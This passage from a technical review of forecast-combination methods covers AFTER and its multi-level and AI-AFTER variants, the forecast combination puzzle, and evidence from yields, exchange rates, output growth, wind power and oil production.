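| Equal | 2.84 | 2.15 | 4.57 | 2.88 |
| Previous best forecast only | −7.97 | −13.39 | 5.71 | 0.00 |

The absolute-error weights beat ordinary AFTER in four of the five subperiods. But their overall MSE was only about 0.24% lower, and Yin and Procasky tested each method against the constant forecast, not against the other combinations. The Huber weights were less consistent. They did best in recessions, but from 1993 to 2004 they did slightly worse than the constant forecast, and they earned the investor less than equal weights did.

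Ordinary AFTER and equal weights gave almost the same results, probably because the candidates were so similar. If two forecasts differ by 0.3 percentage points and monthly errors have a standard deviation of 4, chance moves the log weight ratio by about 0.075 in a typical month and about 0.8 over ten years, so the weights stay fairly even. When the outcome is this noisy and the forecasts are this close, the choice of density can change the combined forecast only slightly.

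## Does it beat picking one model or averaging them all?

In the equity-premium comparison, AFTER did far better than using the previous best forecast but only marginally better than the simple average. Results vary more in other comparisons. Selection can beat AFTER when one candidate is clearly and consistently best, and the simple average often beats it when several candidates contribute useful information.

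### Why selection can be unstable

Forecasters often choose the model with the lowest value of an information criterion, which combines a measure of how poorly the model fits past data with a penalty for each coefficient. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is minus twice the log likelihood plus 2 per coefficient. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 4.6 for 100 observations. When two models differ by one coefficient, AIC selects the larger model if the estimated coefficient is more than about 1.41 standard errors from zero. The threshold is 2.15 for BIC with 100 observations and 1.96 for a conventional 5% significance test.

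Zou and Yang's argument for AFTER in *Combining time series models for forecasting* starts from the point that model selection criteria give similar models similar values when the record is short, so a slight change in the data can change which model is chosen. *Weighted Ranking Procedure for Combining Univariate Time Series Models* (Ankrah, Peiris and Thattil, 2015) summarizes the argument this way.

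An example from Ankrah and colleagues, based on only one simulated series, shows how weak the evidence for a selected model can be. They left the true model out of the candidates and fitted five ARIMA models to 25 observations. The models' scores on a small-sample version of AIC ranged only from 154.2 to 155.6. The model with the lowest score came third in forecasting the next ten observations, with an MSE of 68.9, compared with 60.1 for the most accurate model and 67.4 for the simple average. With 200 observations, the model chosen from 25 observations no longer met their standard for inclusion among the candidates.

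To see when this matters for accuracy, suppose two models differ by one predictor, whose true coefficient is a given number of standard errors from zero. The table gives each method's average squared gap from the best possible forecast, scaled so that always using the larger model gives 1. The calculation assumes that the coefficient's estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error.

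| True coefficient, in standard errors | Always the smaller model | Choice by 5% test | Simple average of the two | Chance that the test picks the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.44 | 1.25 | 52% |
| 5 | 25 | 1.02 | 6.50 | 99.9% |

At two standard errors, the test picks the better model only about half the time, and averaging the models halves the avoidable error. At five standard errors, the test nearly always picks the better model, and averaging is much worse because it gives half the weight to a poor forecast.

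AFTER stays close to the simple average when the choice between models is difficult and approaches selecting one model when it is easy. If it compares the two models' forecasts over the second half of the record, using the correct noise variance, the average log weight ratio corresponds to a weight on the larger model of 0.41, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.997 in the four rows. Chance will move the weights in any one record, but usually less abruptly than a test that switches them between 0 and 1.

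This is consistent with Zou and Yang's finding that AFTER beat selecting a single model in several settings, but the table gives a reason to expect exceptions.

### When should a forecaster combine?

*Time Series Models for Forecasting* (Chen and Yang, 2007) compares a combining algorithm with selection by hypothesis tests. It reports that tests can be very unstable and that a conventional significance level often favours the simpler model too strongly for forecasting. In the example above, the larger model forecasts better whenever the true coefficient exceeds one standard error. At 1.5 standard errors, the smaller model's avoidable error is 2.25 times the larger model's, yet a 5% test picks the larger model only 32% of the time. The test aims to limit false discoveries rather than minimise forecast error.

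Chen and Yang proposed instability measures to help forecasters judge how hard it is to select a single best forecast. The general idea is to change the data slightly and repeat the selection. A forecaster can remove the most recent observations one at a time and count how often the same model is selected, or add a little random noise to the data and measure how much the selected forecast changes.

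For example, suppose an estimated coefficient is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the added noise moves this figure by about 0.3. The result of a 5% test will change about one time in three. If the coefficient is five standard errors from zero, the same noise will almost never change the result.

Counting how often the selected model changes can exaggerate the instability of selection, because two different models may give almost identical forecasts. It therefore helps to measure how much the forecasts change as well. Yuan and Yang (2005), in *Combining linear regression models*, developed such a measure for regression, called perturbation instability in estimation (PIE). They found it useful for deciding whether to select one model or combine several, and proposed a rule of thumb based on its value.

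Chen and Yang recommend combining when selection by testing is considerably unstable. When selection is stable, they found that testing could forecast as well as combining, or better. This fits the result for the 1,000 neural-network forecasts of US growth in an earlier section, where the networks stayed fixed and choosing the one with the lowest past error beat exponential weighting. But even a model that is selected in every repetition may have been chosen because it suited the past, and may fail after a structural break.

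Large comparisons generally favour combining forecasts over selecting one model. Qian and colleagues cite the M4 competition, in which more than sixty teams forecast 100,000 series. The organisers listed the benefit of combining among their main conclusions. But that result covers many ways of combining and does not show that AFTER is the best of them.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Picking one model is easier to beat than the simple average. Clemen noted in 1989 that simple combinations often work well relative to complex ones. Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven developed countries and found the simple average among the best methods. In 2004 they coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones that adapt to past data.

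The usual explanation for why estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights is that weights are hard to estimate and the possible gain is small. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have MSEs of 1.0 and 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which give a combined MSE of 0.815. Equal weights give 0.824, only about 1% more. If a regression estimates the best weights from $n$ past errors, estimation adds about $0.815/n$ to the MSE. The estimated weights need about 90 periods, or more than 22 years of quarterly data, to match equal weights on average.

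Qian and colleagues accept this explanation but add others. In their 2019 paper on the puzzle, they argue that many comparisons lump together cases where the best candidate is hard to improve on and cases where a combination can do much better. They illustrate the difference with two simulations, each using 60 observations to build the forecasts and 40 to combine them.

In the first experiment, a predictor explains part of the outcome. One candidate uses this predictor and the other forecasts a constant. If the predictable part and the noise both have variance 1, the first candidate's long-run MSE is 1. The simple average captures half of the predictable part, so its MSE is 1.25. AFTER matched or beat the simple average in this experiment. Regression weights did worse than the simple average when the predictable part's variance was less than about 0.35 times the noise variance, because of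 estimation error.

In the second simulation, the outcome depends on two predictors and each candidate uses only one. If the predictors are independent, and each predictor and the noise contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome, each candidate has a long-run MSE of 2 and the simple average has 1.5. AFTER does worse than the simple average because chance moves its weights away from equal, even though neither candidate is better.

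Adding the two forecasts, with a weight of one on each, improves on the simple average here because it captures both predictors and lowers the MSE to 1. AFTER cannot do this from the original candidates because its weights must sum to one. An unrestricted regression is free to choose these weights, and it beat the simple average when the predictors were strong. When they were weak, its estimation error again made it worse than the average.

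### When more evidence makes AFTER less accurate

Kajal Lahiri and co-authors proved in 2017 that, in the long run, AFTER tends to put all its weight on the best candidate. This is desirable if that candidate already uses all the useful information in the others. Otherwise, AFTER gradually loses the benefit of averaging.

For the forecasts with MSEs of 1.0 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast ends up less accurate than the simple average as nearly all the weight moves to the better forecast. The combined MSE starts at 0.824 with equal weights. At the weights calculated earlier for a fixed variance of 1, it would rise to 0.837 after 10 periods (with a weight of 0.73 on the better forecast), 0.933 after 24 (0.92) and 0.994 after 50 (0.993). Eventually it is about 21% higher than the MSE of the simple average.

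Whether the weaker forecast deserves any weight depends on the correlation. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the root MSEs of the better and worse forecasts. With unbiased forecasts and weights that sum to one, the worse forecast should have a positive weight if

$$
\rho<\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.
$$

In the example the limit is 0.91. If the correlation is exactly 0.91, the worse forecast adds nothing, and AFTER is right to put all the weight on the better one in the long run. At any lower correlation, the best mixture is more accurate than the better forecast alone. But equal weights beat the better forecast only if the correlation is below 0.82. Between 0.82 and 0.91, giving the worse forecast a small weight improves accuracy, but giving it an equal weight reduces accuracy.

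Increasing the variance in AFTER slows the shift of weight onto one forecast. If the weights use the full error history and one forecast stays better, that forecast still ends up with nearly all the weight. A forecaster who expects averaging to help permanently needs a combination that can keep weight on several forecasts.

### Old weights and screened candidates

Structural breaks can also contribute to the puzzle, because they make old errors a poor guide for setting the weights. Hendry and Clements (2002) point out that combining may help little during an unexpected break, because most forecasts then err in the same direction.

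Qian and colleagues simulated a 150-period series whose dynamics changed after periods 50 and 100. They combined forecasts from six autoregressions and measured accuracy over the last 100 periods. Unlike most tests of AFTER, theirs varied how many past errors counted towards the weights. The table gives each method's MSE divided by that of the simple average.

| Errors used for the weights | Regression | Bates and Granger | AFTER |
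|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

A window of 20 turned AFTER from the worst method into the best, while regression became much less accurate because it had too few errors to estimate its weights well. This is good evidence that forgetting can improve AFTER's forecasts following breaks. However, the design is unusual, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary economic series. Qian and colleagues drew every autoregressive coefficient uniformly between 0 and 1. If they imposed no further restriction, then in 23 of 24 runs the four coefficients in the first 50 periods would sum to more than 1, which makes a series grow explosively.

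The simple average can also benefit when the worst candidates have already been removed. Economists often select reasonable models before they compare ways of combining them, and professional forecasters discard their own poor models before publishing a forecast. The remaining candidates tend to have similar accuracy, which makes equal weights hard to beat.

To test this, Qian and colleagues found the best regression of each size from 1 to 20 predictors, then kept some of these 20 models. The true model had seven predictors, which were independent of one another, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2. When they kept 16 models, AFTER's MSE was 5.5% below the simple average's. When they kept only the best two, the difference was 0.2%. The regression combination was 15.1% worse than the simple average with 16 models and 1.7% worse with two.

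Adding weak candidates has the opposite effect. In the simulation with two useful predictors and the variances used above, adding a forecast based on an irrelevant variable raises the simple average's long-run MSE from 1.5 to 1.89. Adding a duplicate of one of the original forecasts instead raises it to 1.56, because that forecast then has two thirds of the weight. When Qian and colleagues added such candidates, AFTER's accuracy hardly changed. This helps explain AFTER's advantage on the M3-competition series, where some candidates were consistently poor.

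Publication bias may also exaggerate the puzzle. Researchers expect complex methods to beat the simple average, so the opposite result is more interesting to report. Qian and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't measure the size of the effect.

### Multi-level AFTER

A forecaster who does not know whether to trust the simple average can include it as a candidate. Multi-level AFTER does this by running a second round of AFTER on the simple average, the first-level AFTER forecast and a regression combination. The second-level weights depend on the past errors of these three forecasts.

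For example, suppose the simple average has an MSE of 1.5, the first-level AFTER forecast 1.8 and the regression 1.2. With a fixed variance of 1.2 and equal starting weights, the second level would on average give the simple average a weight of about 0.21, the first-level AFTER forecast 0.06 and the regression 0.73 after ten periods, and the regression more than 0.99 after 40. If noise in the regression's estimated weights raised its MSE enough that the simple average had the lowest, most of the weight would move to the simple average.

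Qian and colleagues prove a risk bound for this procedure when the candidates stay within a fixed distance of the conditional mean and the noise has light tails. Its average risk exceeds that of the simple average or the regression by at most a constant divided by the number of periods. The bound on its excess risk over the best original candidate also includes the logarithm of the number of candidates.

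Two simulations illustrate the forecast combination puzzle. In the one where a candidate had the right model, multi-level AFTER performed much like AFTER. In the other, where each candidate used a different predictor, it performed much like combining by regression when the signal-to-noise ratio was above about 0.5, and much like the simple average when the ratio was lower.

Qian and colleagues then tested it on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 13 or 14 forecasters for 1968 to 1990 and 19 for 2000 to 2013. Lahiri and co-authors had filled in missing forecasts by regression. Qian and colleagues used the first 20 periods to set the initial weights. The table gives MSEs relative to that of the simple average, as a mean across forecasts one to four quarters ahead.

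| Variable and period | Regression | Bates and Granger | AFTER | Multi-level AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1968–1990 | 1.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Output growth, 1968–1990 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment, 1968–1990 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inflation, 2000–2013 | 5.70 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Output growth, 2000–2013 | 6.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment, 2000–2013 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

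Multi-level AFTER kept nearly all of AFTER's gains and removed most of its losses. It did worse than the simple average in three of the six cases, but never by more than 2%. When missing forecasts were filled in with simple averages instead, it did worse by at most 3%. In the table, it beats the simple average by 2.7% on average, compared with 1.8% for Bates and Granger's inverse-MSE weights. These gains are modest, and a forecaster could reasonably prefer the simpler inverse-MSE rule.

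Regression was a poor choice for the first level here because, in the later period, it started by estimating 19 weights from only 20 outcomes. It had little influence at the second level, but a regression with non-negative weights that sum to one might have been a more useful candidate.

The printed formula also makes AFTER more sensitive to individual errors than the stepwise formula does, because it divides each squared error by the variance instead of twice the variance. An error of three standard deviations therefore lowers a candidate's log weight by 9 instead of 4.5. If every candidate's variance estimate equals its MSE, the average movement of the weights stays the same, but random movements caused by the squared errors double. This could increase AFTER's losses to the simple average when the candidates are similar.

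### AI-AFTER tests which goal fits

Qian and colleagues later proposed AI-AFTER, where the letters stand for adaptation and improvement. It first tests whether a combination can beat the best original candidate. The main steps are these:

1. Set aside the first part of the record to estimate initial combination weights. Their simulations used one third.
2. Build a range of combined forecasts, including regressions with different numbers of candidates, inverse-MSE weights, the simple average and the median.
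3. Forecast each remaining period using only earlier outcomes, and find the original candidate and the combined forecast with the lowest MSEs.
4. Compare these two forecasts with a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, which asks whether the average difference in their squared errors is larger than chance would explain.
5. If the p-value is below 0.1, run AFTER on the combined forecasts. Otherwise, run it on the original candidates.
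6. As a safeguard, run AFTER on all the original and combined forecasts together.
7. Run AFTER once more on the two forecasts from steps 5 and 6.

Suppose the best combination's squared error is lower by 0.2 on average over 66 periods, and the differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then $1/\sqrt{66}=0.123$, which gives a test statistic of 1.62 and a p-value of about 0.05. AI-AFTER would run AFTER on the combined forecasts in step 5.

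The test compares the best original candidate with the best combination. If there are many more combinations than original candidates, one combination is more likely to look good by chance. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues recommend randomly relabelling the forecasts as "original" or "combined" many times, repeating the comparison each time, and checking the observed p-value against those from the random labels.

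The safeguard protects against a wrong test result. The last run of AFTER has two candidates, so it adds only about $\ln 2=0.69$ to the logarithmic penalty. AI-AFTER uses the test to choose a direction but can still correct that choice based on later errors.

### How well did the test work in simulations?

Qian and colleagues tried AI-AFTER in two regression settings and two autoregressive ones. Both regression settings had 30 predictors, six of which affected the outcome. In the adaptation setting, one candidate used exactly those six predictors, while 29 others used random subsets of all 30. In the improvement setting, each candidate used a single predictor.

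The autoregressive settings used the same six candidates. In the adaptation case, one of them had the correct form. In the improvement case, the outcome depended on two outside variables, but no candidate used both. The next table gives each method's average MSE relative to the simple average over 200 simulated records, with 100 observations available for combining. Restricted regression requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

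| Setting | Test favours improvement | AI-AFTER | AFTER | Unrestricted regression | Restricted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, adaptation | 1.0% | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.909 | 0.802 |
| Regression, improvement | 100% | 0.386 | 0.735 | 0.419 | 0.637 |
| Autoregression, adaptation | 0.5% | 0.981 | 0.978 | 1.013 | 0.978 |
| Autoregression, improvement | 39.5% | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.908 | 0.940 |

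AI-AFTER was almost as accurate as AFTER in the adaptation cases and much more accurate in the improvement cases. In the last row, the test failed to detect that improvement was possible in about 60% of the records, yet AI-AFTER's MSE was within 1% of unrestricted regression's. This is probably largely because the safeguard includes the combined forecasts whatever the test result.

With 300 observations, the test detected the opportunity in 99% of those records, and AI-AFTER's ratio fell to 0.878. AFTER's ratio was 0.998, so a longer record did not help it beat the simple average. This fits Lahiri's result about where AFTER's weights end up.

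### Output growth in seven countries

The most relevant real test used data that Stock and Watson had analysed in 2003, before they named the puzzle. Qian and colleagues forecast growth in GDP for six countries and in industrial production for seven, both one and two years ahead. That gave 26 cases, each with 26 to 64 candidate forecasts. Each candidate used the variable's own past and one other predictor, such as an interest rate or a stock price. The data ran from 1959 to 1999, and the comparison covered the last 20 outcomes in each case.

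| Method | Cases with a lower MSE than the simple average | Worst MSE relative to the simple average | Average loss over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-AFTER | 23 of 26 | 1.44 | 0.0337 |
| Restricted regression | 19 of 26 | 1.91 | 0.0381 |
| Unrestricted regression | 16 of 26 | 3.20 | 0.0426 |
| Bates and Granger | 20 of 26 | 1.08 | 0.0448 |
| Simple average | | | 0.0503 |
| AFTER | 8 of 26 | 7.08 | 0.0722 |

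The average loss weights each case by the inverse of the series' variance, so volatile series do not dominate. By this measure, AI-AFTER's loss was 33% below the simple average's, while AFTER's was 44% above it. AFTER did worst on US GDP, where its MSE was about six times the simple average's for forecasts one year ahead and seven times for those two years ahead.

AFTER was poorly suited to these data because no candidate model stayed reliably accurate. Stock and Watson had found that a model's success in one period did not predict its success in the next. The test results pointed to improvement in 21 of the 26 cases.

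The safeguard seems to have helped here too. For German GDP one year ahead, the test gave a p-value of 0.76 and so favoured adaptation. AFTER's MSE was 2.7 times the simple average's, while AI-AFTER's was 0.535 times the simple average's.

AI-AFTER was still less accurate than the simple average in three cases. Its MSE was 44% higher for US GDP one year ahead, 8% higher for British GDP two years ahead and 7% higher for Canadian GDP one year ahead. It also did worse than ordinary AFTER on British industrial production two years ahead, with a ratio of 0.815 against 0.337. Restricted regression did better than AI-AFTER in 11 of the 26 cases, and the difference between their average losses was about equal to the standard error of either average.

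The 26 cases amount to fewer than 26 independent tests, because the countries' economies move together and growth rates over one or two years overlap when measured every quarter. Twenty quarterly outcomes cover only five separate one-year periods, or two and a half two-year periods.

The methods that learn from past errors may also have benefited from outcomes that forecasters would not yet have known. The steps that Qian and colleagues describe use all outcomes up to the previous period, but someone forecasting growth over the coming year would not yet know the last three, and someone forecasting two-year growth would not know the last seven. If the study followed the steps literally, its weights used these outcomes too early. A forecaster applying either remedy to long horizons should update the weights and run the test using only errors already known when making the forecast.

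## How have the variants done on yields, exchange rates, inflation and wind power?

Most tests of AFTER use only one choice of error variance, so they cannot show whether another would have done better. Jinjun Liu and Ming-Yen Cheng compared three choices on US Treasury yields in two related papers, and in both, a fixed variance of 1 did better than the two estimated variances. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* measures the returns from trading on the combined forecasts, and *Forecasting the Treasury Yield Curve* (2026) reports the forecast errors.

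### Trading on the yield forecasts

The trading comparison covers 15 maturities and 80 months from 2019 to 2025. One pool of candidates has ten random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and differ only in their random seed. The other has ten versions of a linear model that describes the yield curve by its level, slope and curvature. These versions add one to ten factors that summarise 111 economic indicators. For each maturity, Liu and Cheng compute the weights from the last 24 monthly errors, using the single-variance formula.

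Each month, the trading rule turns the 15 combined forecasts into a bond position, allowing for the size and correlation of past forecast errors. It scales the position to keep its predicted volatility constant. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, the average return per unit of risk.

| Weights | Ten random forests | Ten linear models |
|---|---|---|
| AFTER, rolling variance | 1.128 | 0.535 |
| AFTER, exponentially weighted variance | 1.166 | 0.525 |
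| AFTER, fixed variance of 1 | 1.205 | 0.544 |
| Equal | 1.183 | 0.545 |

The fixed variance has the highest ratio of the three in both pools, but its weights are also the closest to equal. At the ten-year maturity, the linear models' root MSEs ranged from 29.3 to 31.0 basis points. If the errors are in percentage points and a 24-month window has these same root MSEs, a variance of 1 gives the best model only 1.13 times the weight of the worst. This would explain why the fixed variance and equal weights have almost the same ratio in the linear pool. Each of the two estimated variances has the lower ratio in one pool, so there is no consistent evidence for choosing one over the other.

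Some of the differences may be due to chance. If the ratios are annualised, as is customary, a ratio of 1.2 from 80 months has a standard error of about 0.4. The difference between two versions has a much smaller standard error, because their returns move together, but Liu and Cheng do not report it. If the two versions' monthly returns had a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, and the gap of 0.077 between the fixed and rolling variances could easily be due to chance. If the correlation were 0.999, the standard error would be about 0.02, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

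A Sharpe ratio is also a poor measure of forecast accuracy. The trading rule rescales every position, so doubling all the predicted yield changes leaves the trades unchanged but could greatly increase the MSE. At 13 of the 15 maturities, all ten models in the linear pool were significantly less accurate than a forecast of no change, yet trading on their combinations still had a positive Sharpe ratio.

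Liu and Cheng included the combinations only as baselines for trading rules that hold no position when the forecast signal is too weak. They therefore had little reason to tune AFTER, and they used the same window and discount factor for every maturity.

### Forecast errors in a mixed pool

*Forecasting the Treasury Yield Curve* provides a harder test because it also pools the ten forests with the ten linear models, and the candidates in that pool differ a lot in accuracy. At the three-year maturity, for example, the forests had an average root MSE of 17 basis points and the linear models about 35. This paper uses a 20-month window for AFTER and centres both estimated variances, so they leave out each candidate's mean error. The next table gives the root MSE of one-month-ahead forecasts in basis points, averaged over the 15 maturities.

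| Weights | Mixed pool of 20 | Ten forests only |
|---|---|---|
| AFTER, rolling variance | 19.7 | 21.1 |
| AFTER, exponentially weighted variance | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| AFTER, fixed variance of 1 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| Inverse root MSE | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| Equal | 14.4 | 21.2 |
| Lowest past MSE only | 16.8 | 21.4 |

When the pool contained only forests, the choice of weights hardly mattered. In the mixed pool, the fixed variance beat both estimated variances at every maturity and equal weights at 12 of the 15. The rolling variance did worse than equal weights at 14 maturities, and the exponentially weighted variance did worse at all 15.

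Centring probably explains most of the rolling variance's poor result. Without it, the single-variance formula would reduce to inverse root-MSE weights, which averaged 12.2, compared with 19.7 for the rolling variance. Those weights used 24 months of errors instead of 20, but four extra months are unlikely to make such a large difference.

Centring can favour the less accurate candidates. Suppose a forest and a linear model both have a mean error of 8 basis points over 20 months, but the standard deviation of the errors is 15 for the forest and 33 for the linear model. Their root MSEs are then 17 and 34, close to the actual figures at three years. The formula nevertheless gives the linear model about four times as much weight as the forest, because the same 8-point bias is larger relative to the forest's standard deviation.

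The fixed variance of 1 avoids this problem, but its good performance depends on the units used for the errors, a choice that has nothing to do with forecasting. Liu and Cheng appear to have used percentage points, judging by their results. At three years, that would give each forest about 2.6 times the weight of each linear model, and the ten forests together 72% of the total weight. If they had used basis points, the rule would nearly always have chosen the past winner, and its average root MSE would have been close to 16.8. With yields written as decimals, the weights would have been almost equal and the average root MSE close to 14.4.

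Liu and Cheng also tried exponential weights based on the average of each candidate's three largest errors in the last 24 months, with a learning rate of 5. In the mixed pool, these weights gave an average root MSE of 13.7, better than equal weights but worse than AFTER with a fixed variance.

This loss penalizes only forecasts that are too low, because it is designed for bondholders, who lose money when yields turn out higher than forecast. A model that always forecasts yields one percentage point too high has a loss of −1, while a perfect model has a loss of 0. The rule would give the biased model $\exp(5)$, or about 148, times as much weight. This might suit someone who wants protection from rising yields, but it is a poor way to find an accurate forecast.

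The lowest average, 11.6, came from a version of Bates and Granger's minimum-variance weights. It adds 0.05 to every candidate's error variance before calculating the weights, which makes them less sensitive to noisy estimates of the correlations. When it added only one millionth, the average was 21.5. Allowing for correlations therefore helped in this pool, but only after a substantial correction for estimation error.

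### Had the forests already seen the answers?

The random-forest results may overstate the forests' accuracy. To forecast the yield in month $t+1$, Liu and Cheng fit a forest to 60 pairs of predictors and later yields. As they describe the procedure, the last pair contains the yield for month $t+1$ itself. If their program followed this description, each forest was trained on the yield it was meant to forecast.

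The reported errors are consistent with this problem. For the three-month yield, the forests had a root MSE of 24.5 basis points one month ahead and 24.6 twelve months ahead, while the basic linear model's rose from 24.3 to 135.3. More unexpected news arrives over a year than over a month, so genuine forecasts should be less accurate at the longer horizon.

Such a leak would have affected all the weighting rules, so their ranking within the forest pool might still be right even if the Sharpe ratios are too high. But in the mixed pool, the leak would favour any rule that gives more weight to the forests, including AFTER with a fixed variance.

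The figures for the forest pool have another inconsistency. For the thirty-year yield, the ten forests had root MSEs between 10.9 and 15.7 basis points, but the paper lists 25.1 for their simple average. An average cannot have a higher root MSE than the worst forecast in it over the same months. Either the two sets of figures cover different months or forests, or one of them is wrong.

### Exchange rates and a common variance

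In *Forecasting and Combining Competing Models of Exchange Rate Determination*, Altavilla and De Grauwe (2006) used a common variance for all candidates instead of a separate one for each. They forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the euro, the pound and the yen up to eight quarters ahead. They initially estimated the models on data from 1970 to 1989 and made forecasts for 1990 to 2005. Altavilla and De Grauwe (2010) published the study in *Applied Economics* under the same title.

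The six candidates differed from one another much more than ten runs of one forest with different seeds. The simplest was a random walk, which forecasts no change. Another modelled regular cycles, and a third linked the exchange rate to differences between the countries in output, inflation and interest rates. The other three allowed the exchange rate's behaviour to change, either when the rate moved far from its long-run level or when the economy switched between hidden states.

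For candidate $i$, the weight was

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\sum_{r=1}^{t-1}e_{i,r}^2\right),
$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the conditional variance of the exchange rate, meaning its variance given what is known at the time. The sum includes the whole error history. Because all the candidates share one variance, bias carries no extra penalty, unlike in Liu and Cheng's centred versions.

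Altavilla and De Grauwe take similar weights to mean that the models were about equally accurate at the time. But similar weights could also mean that the exchange rate had become more volatile, because the formula divides each model's whole record of past errors by the current variance.

The weights varied more at longer horizons. For one-quarter forecasts of the yen, they stayed roughly between 0.09 and 0.21, close to the equal weight of 0.17. For four- and eight-quarter forecasts of the euro, one model's weight sometimes exceeded 0.75.

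The scale of the errors may explain part of this pattern. The error variance of a random walk is eight times as large at eight quarters as at one. If $\sigma_t^2$ is always the one-quarter variance, the log weight ratio in favor of a candidate with a 10% lower MSE grows eight times as fast at the longer horizon. Suppose $\sigma_t^2$ is 1 and the one-quarter MSEs are 1.0 and 1.1. After 40 errors, the expected log weight ratio is 2, which gives the better model 88% of the weight. At eight quarters, the MSEs are 8.0 and 8.8, so the expected log ratio is 16 and the better model gets practically all the weight. $\sigma_t^2$ should therefore be the error variance at the horizon being forecast.

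Altavilla and De Grauwe found that linear models tended to do better at short horizons, especially when the exchange rate was near its long-run level, while nonlinear models did better at long horizons, especially when the rate was far from that level. Combined forecasts were generally more accurate than those from any single model. Combining should help here because the best model changes with both the horizon and the exchange rate's distance from its long-run level.

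But the study compared the combination only with its six candidates, not with their simple average. For the one-quarter yen forecasts, the weights were so even that AFTER was almost a simple average. The study is evidence for combining exchange-rate forecasts, but it cannot show how much the exponential weights contributed.

As in the study of output growth in seven countries, the long-horizon weights may have used some outcomes before they were known. If $t$ is the quarter being forecast, as the notation suggests, the eight-quarter weights include seven errors that a forecaster would not yet know. Those errors would be very useful, because consecutive eight-quarter errors from a random walk share seven of their eight quarterly shocks and have a correlation of 0.875. Because of this overlap, the 54 eight-quarter forecasts for each currency cover fewer than eight separate two-year periods.

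### Inflation

The evidence on inflation is mixed and comes mainly from the survey results of Zhao and of Qian and colleagues, described in earlier sections. It does not isolate the effect of the variance estimate, because the two studies differed in how they grouped the forecasters, reset the weights and averaged over horizons. A useful test would change only the variance estimate and keep the forecasters, horizon and error history the same.

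### Wind power

A wind farm operator often has several forecasts of the same output, and the most accurate one can change. *Adaptive combination of forecasts with application to wind energy* (Sánchez, 2008) develops a combination rule for this problem, called AEC. The rule is designed for adaptation and tends to behave like the best available forecast as conditions change.

Sánchez also proposed a two-step version. The first step combines the original forecasts in several ways, including AEC, and the second combines the results with AEC. Multi-level AFTER has the same structure. Sánchez tested the procedures on two wind farms and reported an advantage. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gain, the variance estimate or the error window.

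Limiting how long old errors count is especially important when data are frequent. If forecasts arrive every hour and two candidates swap accuracy after 30 days, a rule that uses the full history needs another 720 forecasts before it ranks the newly better one first. A 48-hour window would do so after about a day, but its ranking would be unreliable, partly because hourly errors are likely to persist, so 48 of them contain less information than 48 independent errors.

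### Oil production and missing outcomes

Oil companies use computer models of underground reservoirs to forecast production, but it is hard to find a model that fits all the past measurements. In *Sequential model aggregation for production forecasting* (2019), Deswarte, Gervais and colleagues instead combined forecasts from a set of possible reservoir models. They tested this on Brugge, an artificial reservoir designed for such comparisons, forecasting quantities such as pressure and oil flow at individual wells.

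One of their methods was the exponentially weighted average, which is the same as AFTER with a common fixed variance if the learning rate is constant. They also tried ridge regression and lasso, which can give negative weights and do not require the weights to sum to one. Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Lasso's penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which often makes many weights exactly zero.

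Deswarte and colleagues chose methods that do not need a statistical model of the outcomes. For ridge regression, they give a bound that holds for any sequence within fixed limits. The bound is relative to the best fixed weights whose squares sum to at most a chosen value. They knew of no comparable guarantee for Lasso.

The guarantee for ridge regression is much looser than the one for matching a single model. Suppose there are ten models, all outcomes and forecasts lie between −1 and 1, and the squares of the comparison weights sum to at most one. Over 100 periods, the ridge bound with the best penalty allows an average squared error about 3.0 above the target, even though no model's squared error can exceed 4. For exponential weights, the figure is 0.18 with the highest safe learning rate from the earlier section on guarantees. Over 10,000 periods, the figures fall to about 0.50 and 0.002.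 Ridge regression may still forecast better because its target is more ambitious, but its bound guarantees little over a short record.

Planning an oil field also requires forecasts for long periods, during which no new outcomes arrive to update the weights. Deswarte and colleagues therefore estimated how quickly production or pressure could plausibly rise or fall, then updated the weights as though each possible series of outcomes had happened. The range of the resulting combined forecasts gives a forecast interval. They widened it when necessary to allow for measurement noise and shifted it to correct for errors at the start of the forecast period.

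For example, suppose two models have equal weights, and the first forecasts 100 for each of the next five months while the second forecasts 110. The common variance is 100, and the plausible outcomes lie between the two forecasts. If the first four outcomes are all 100, the first model's weight rises to 0.88, and the combined forecast for the fifth month is 101.2. If all four are 110, the combined forecast is 108.8. The interval for the fifth month is therefore 101.2 to 108.8, while the first month has a single forecast of 105.

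Raising the variance from 100 to 400 would narrow the fifth-month interval to between 103.8 and 106.2, because the same hypothetical outcomes would change the weights less, but the reservoir would be no easier to forecast. Before any adjustment, the interval stays within the range of the models' forecasts, so it cannot allow for an error that all the models share.
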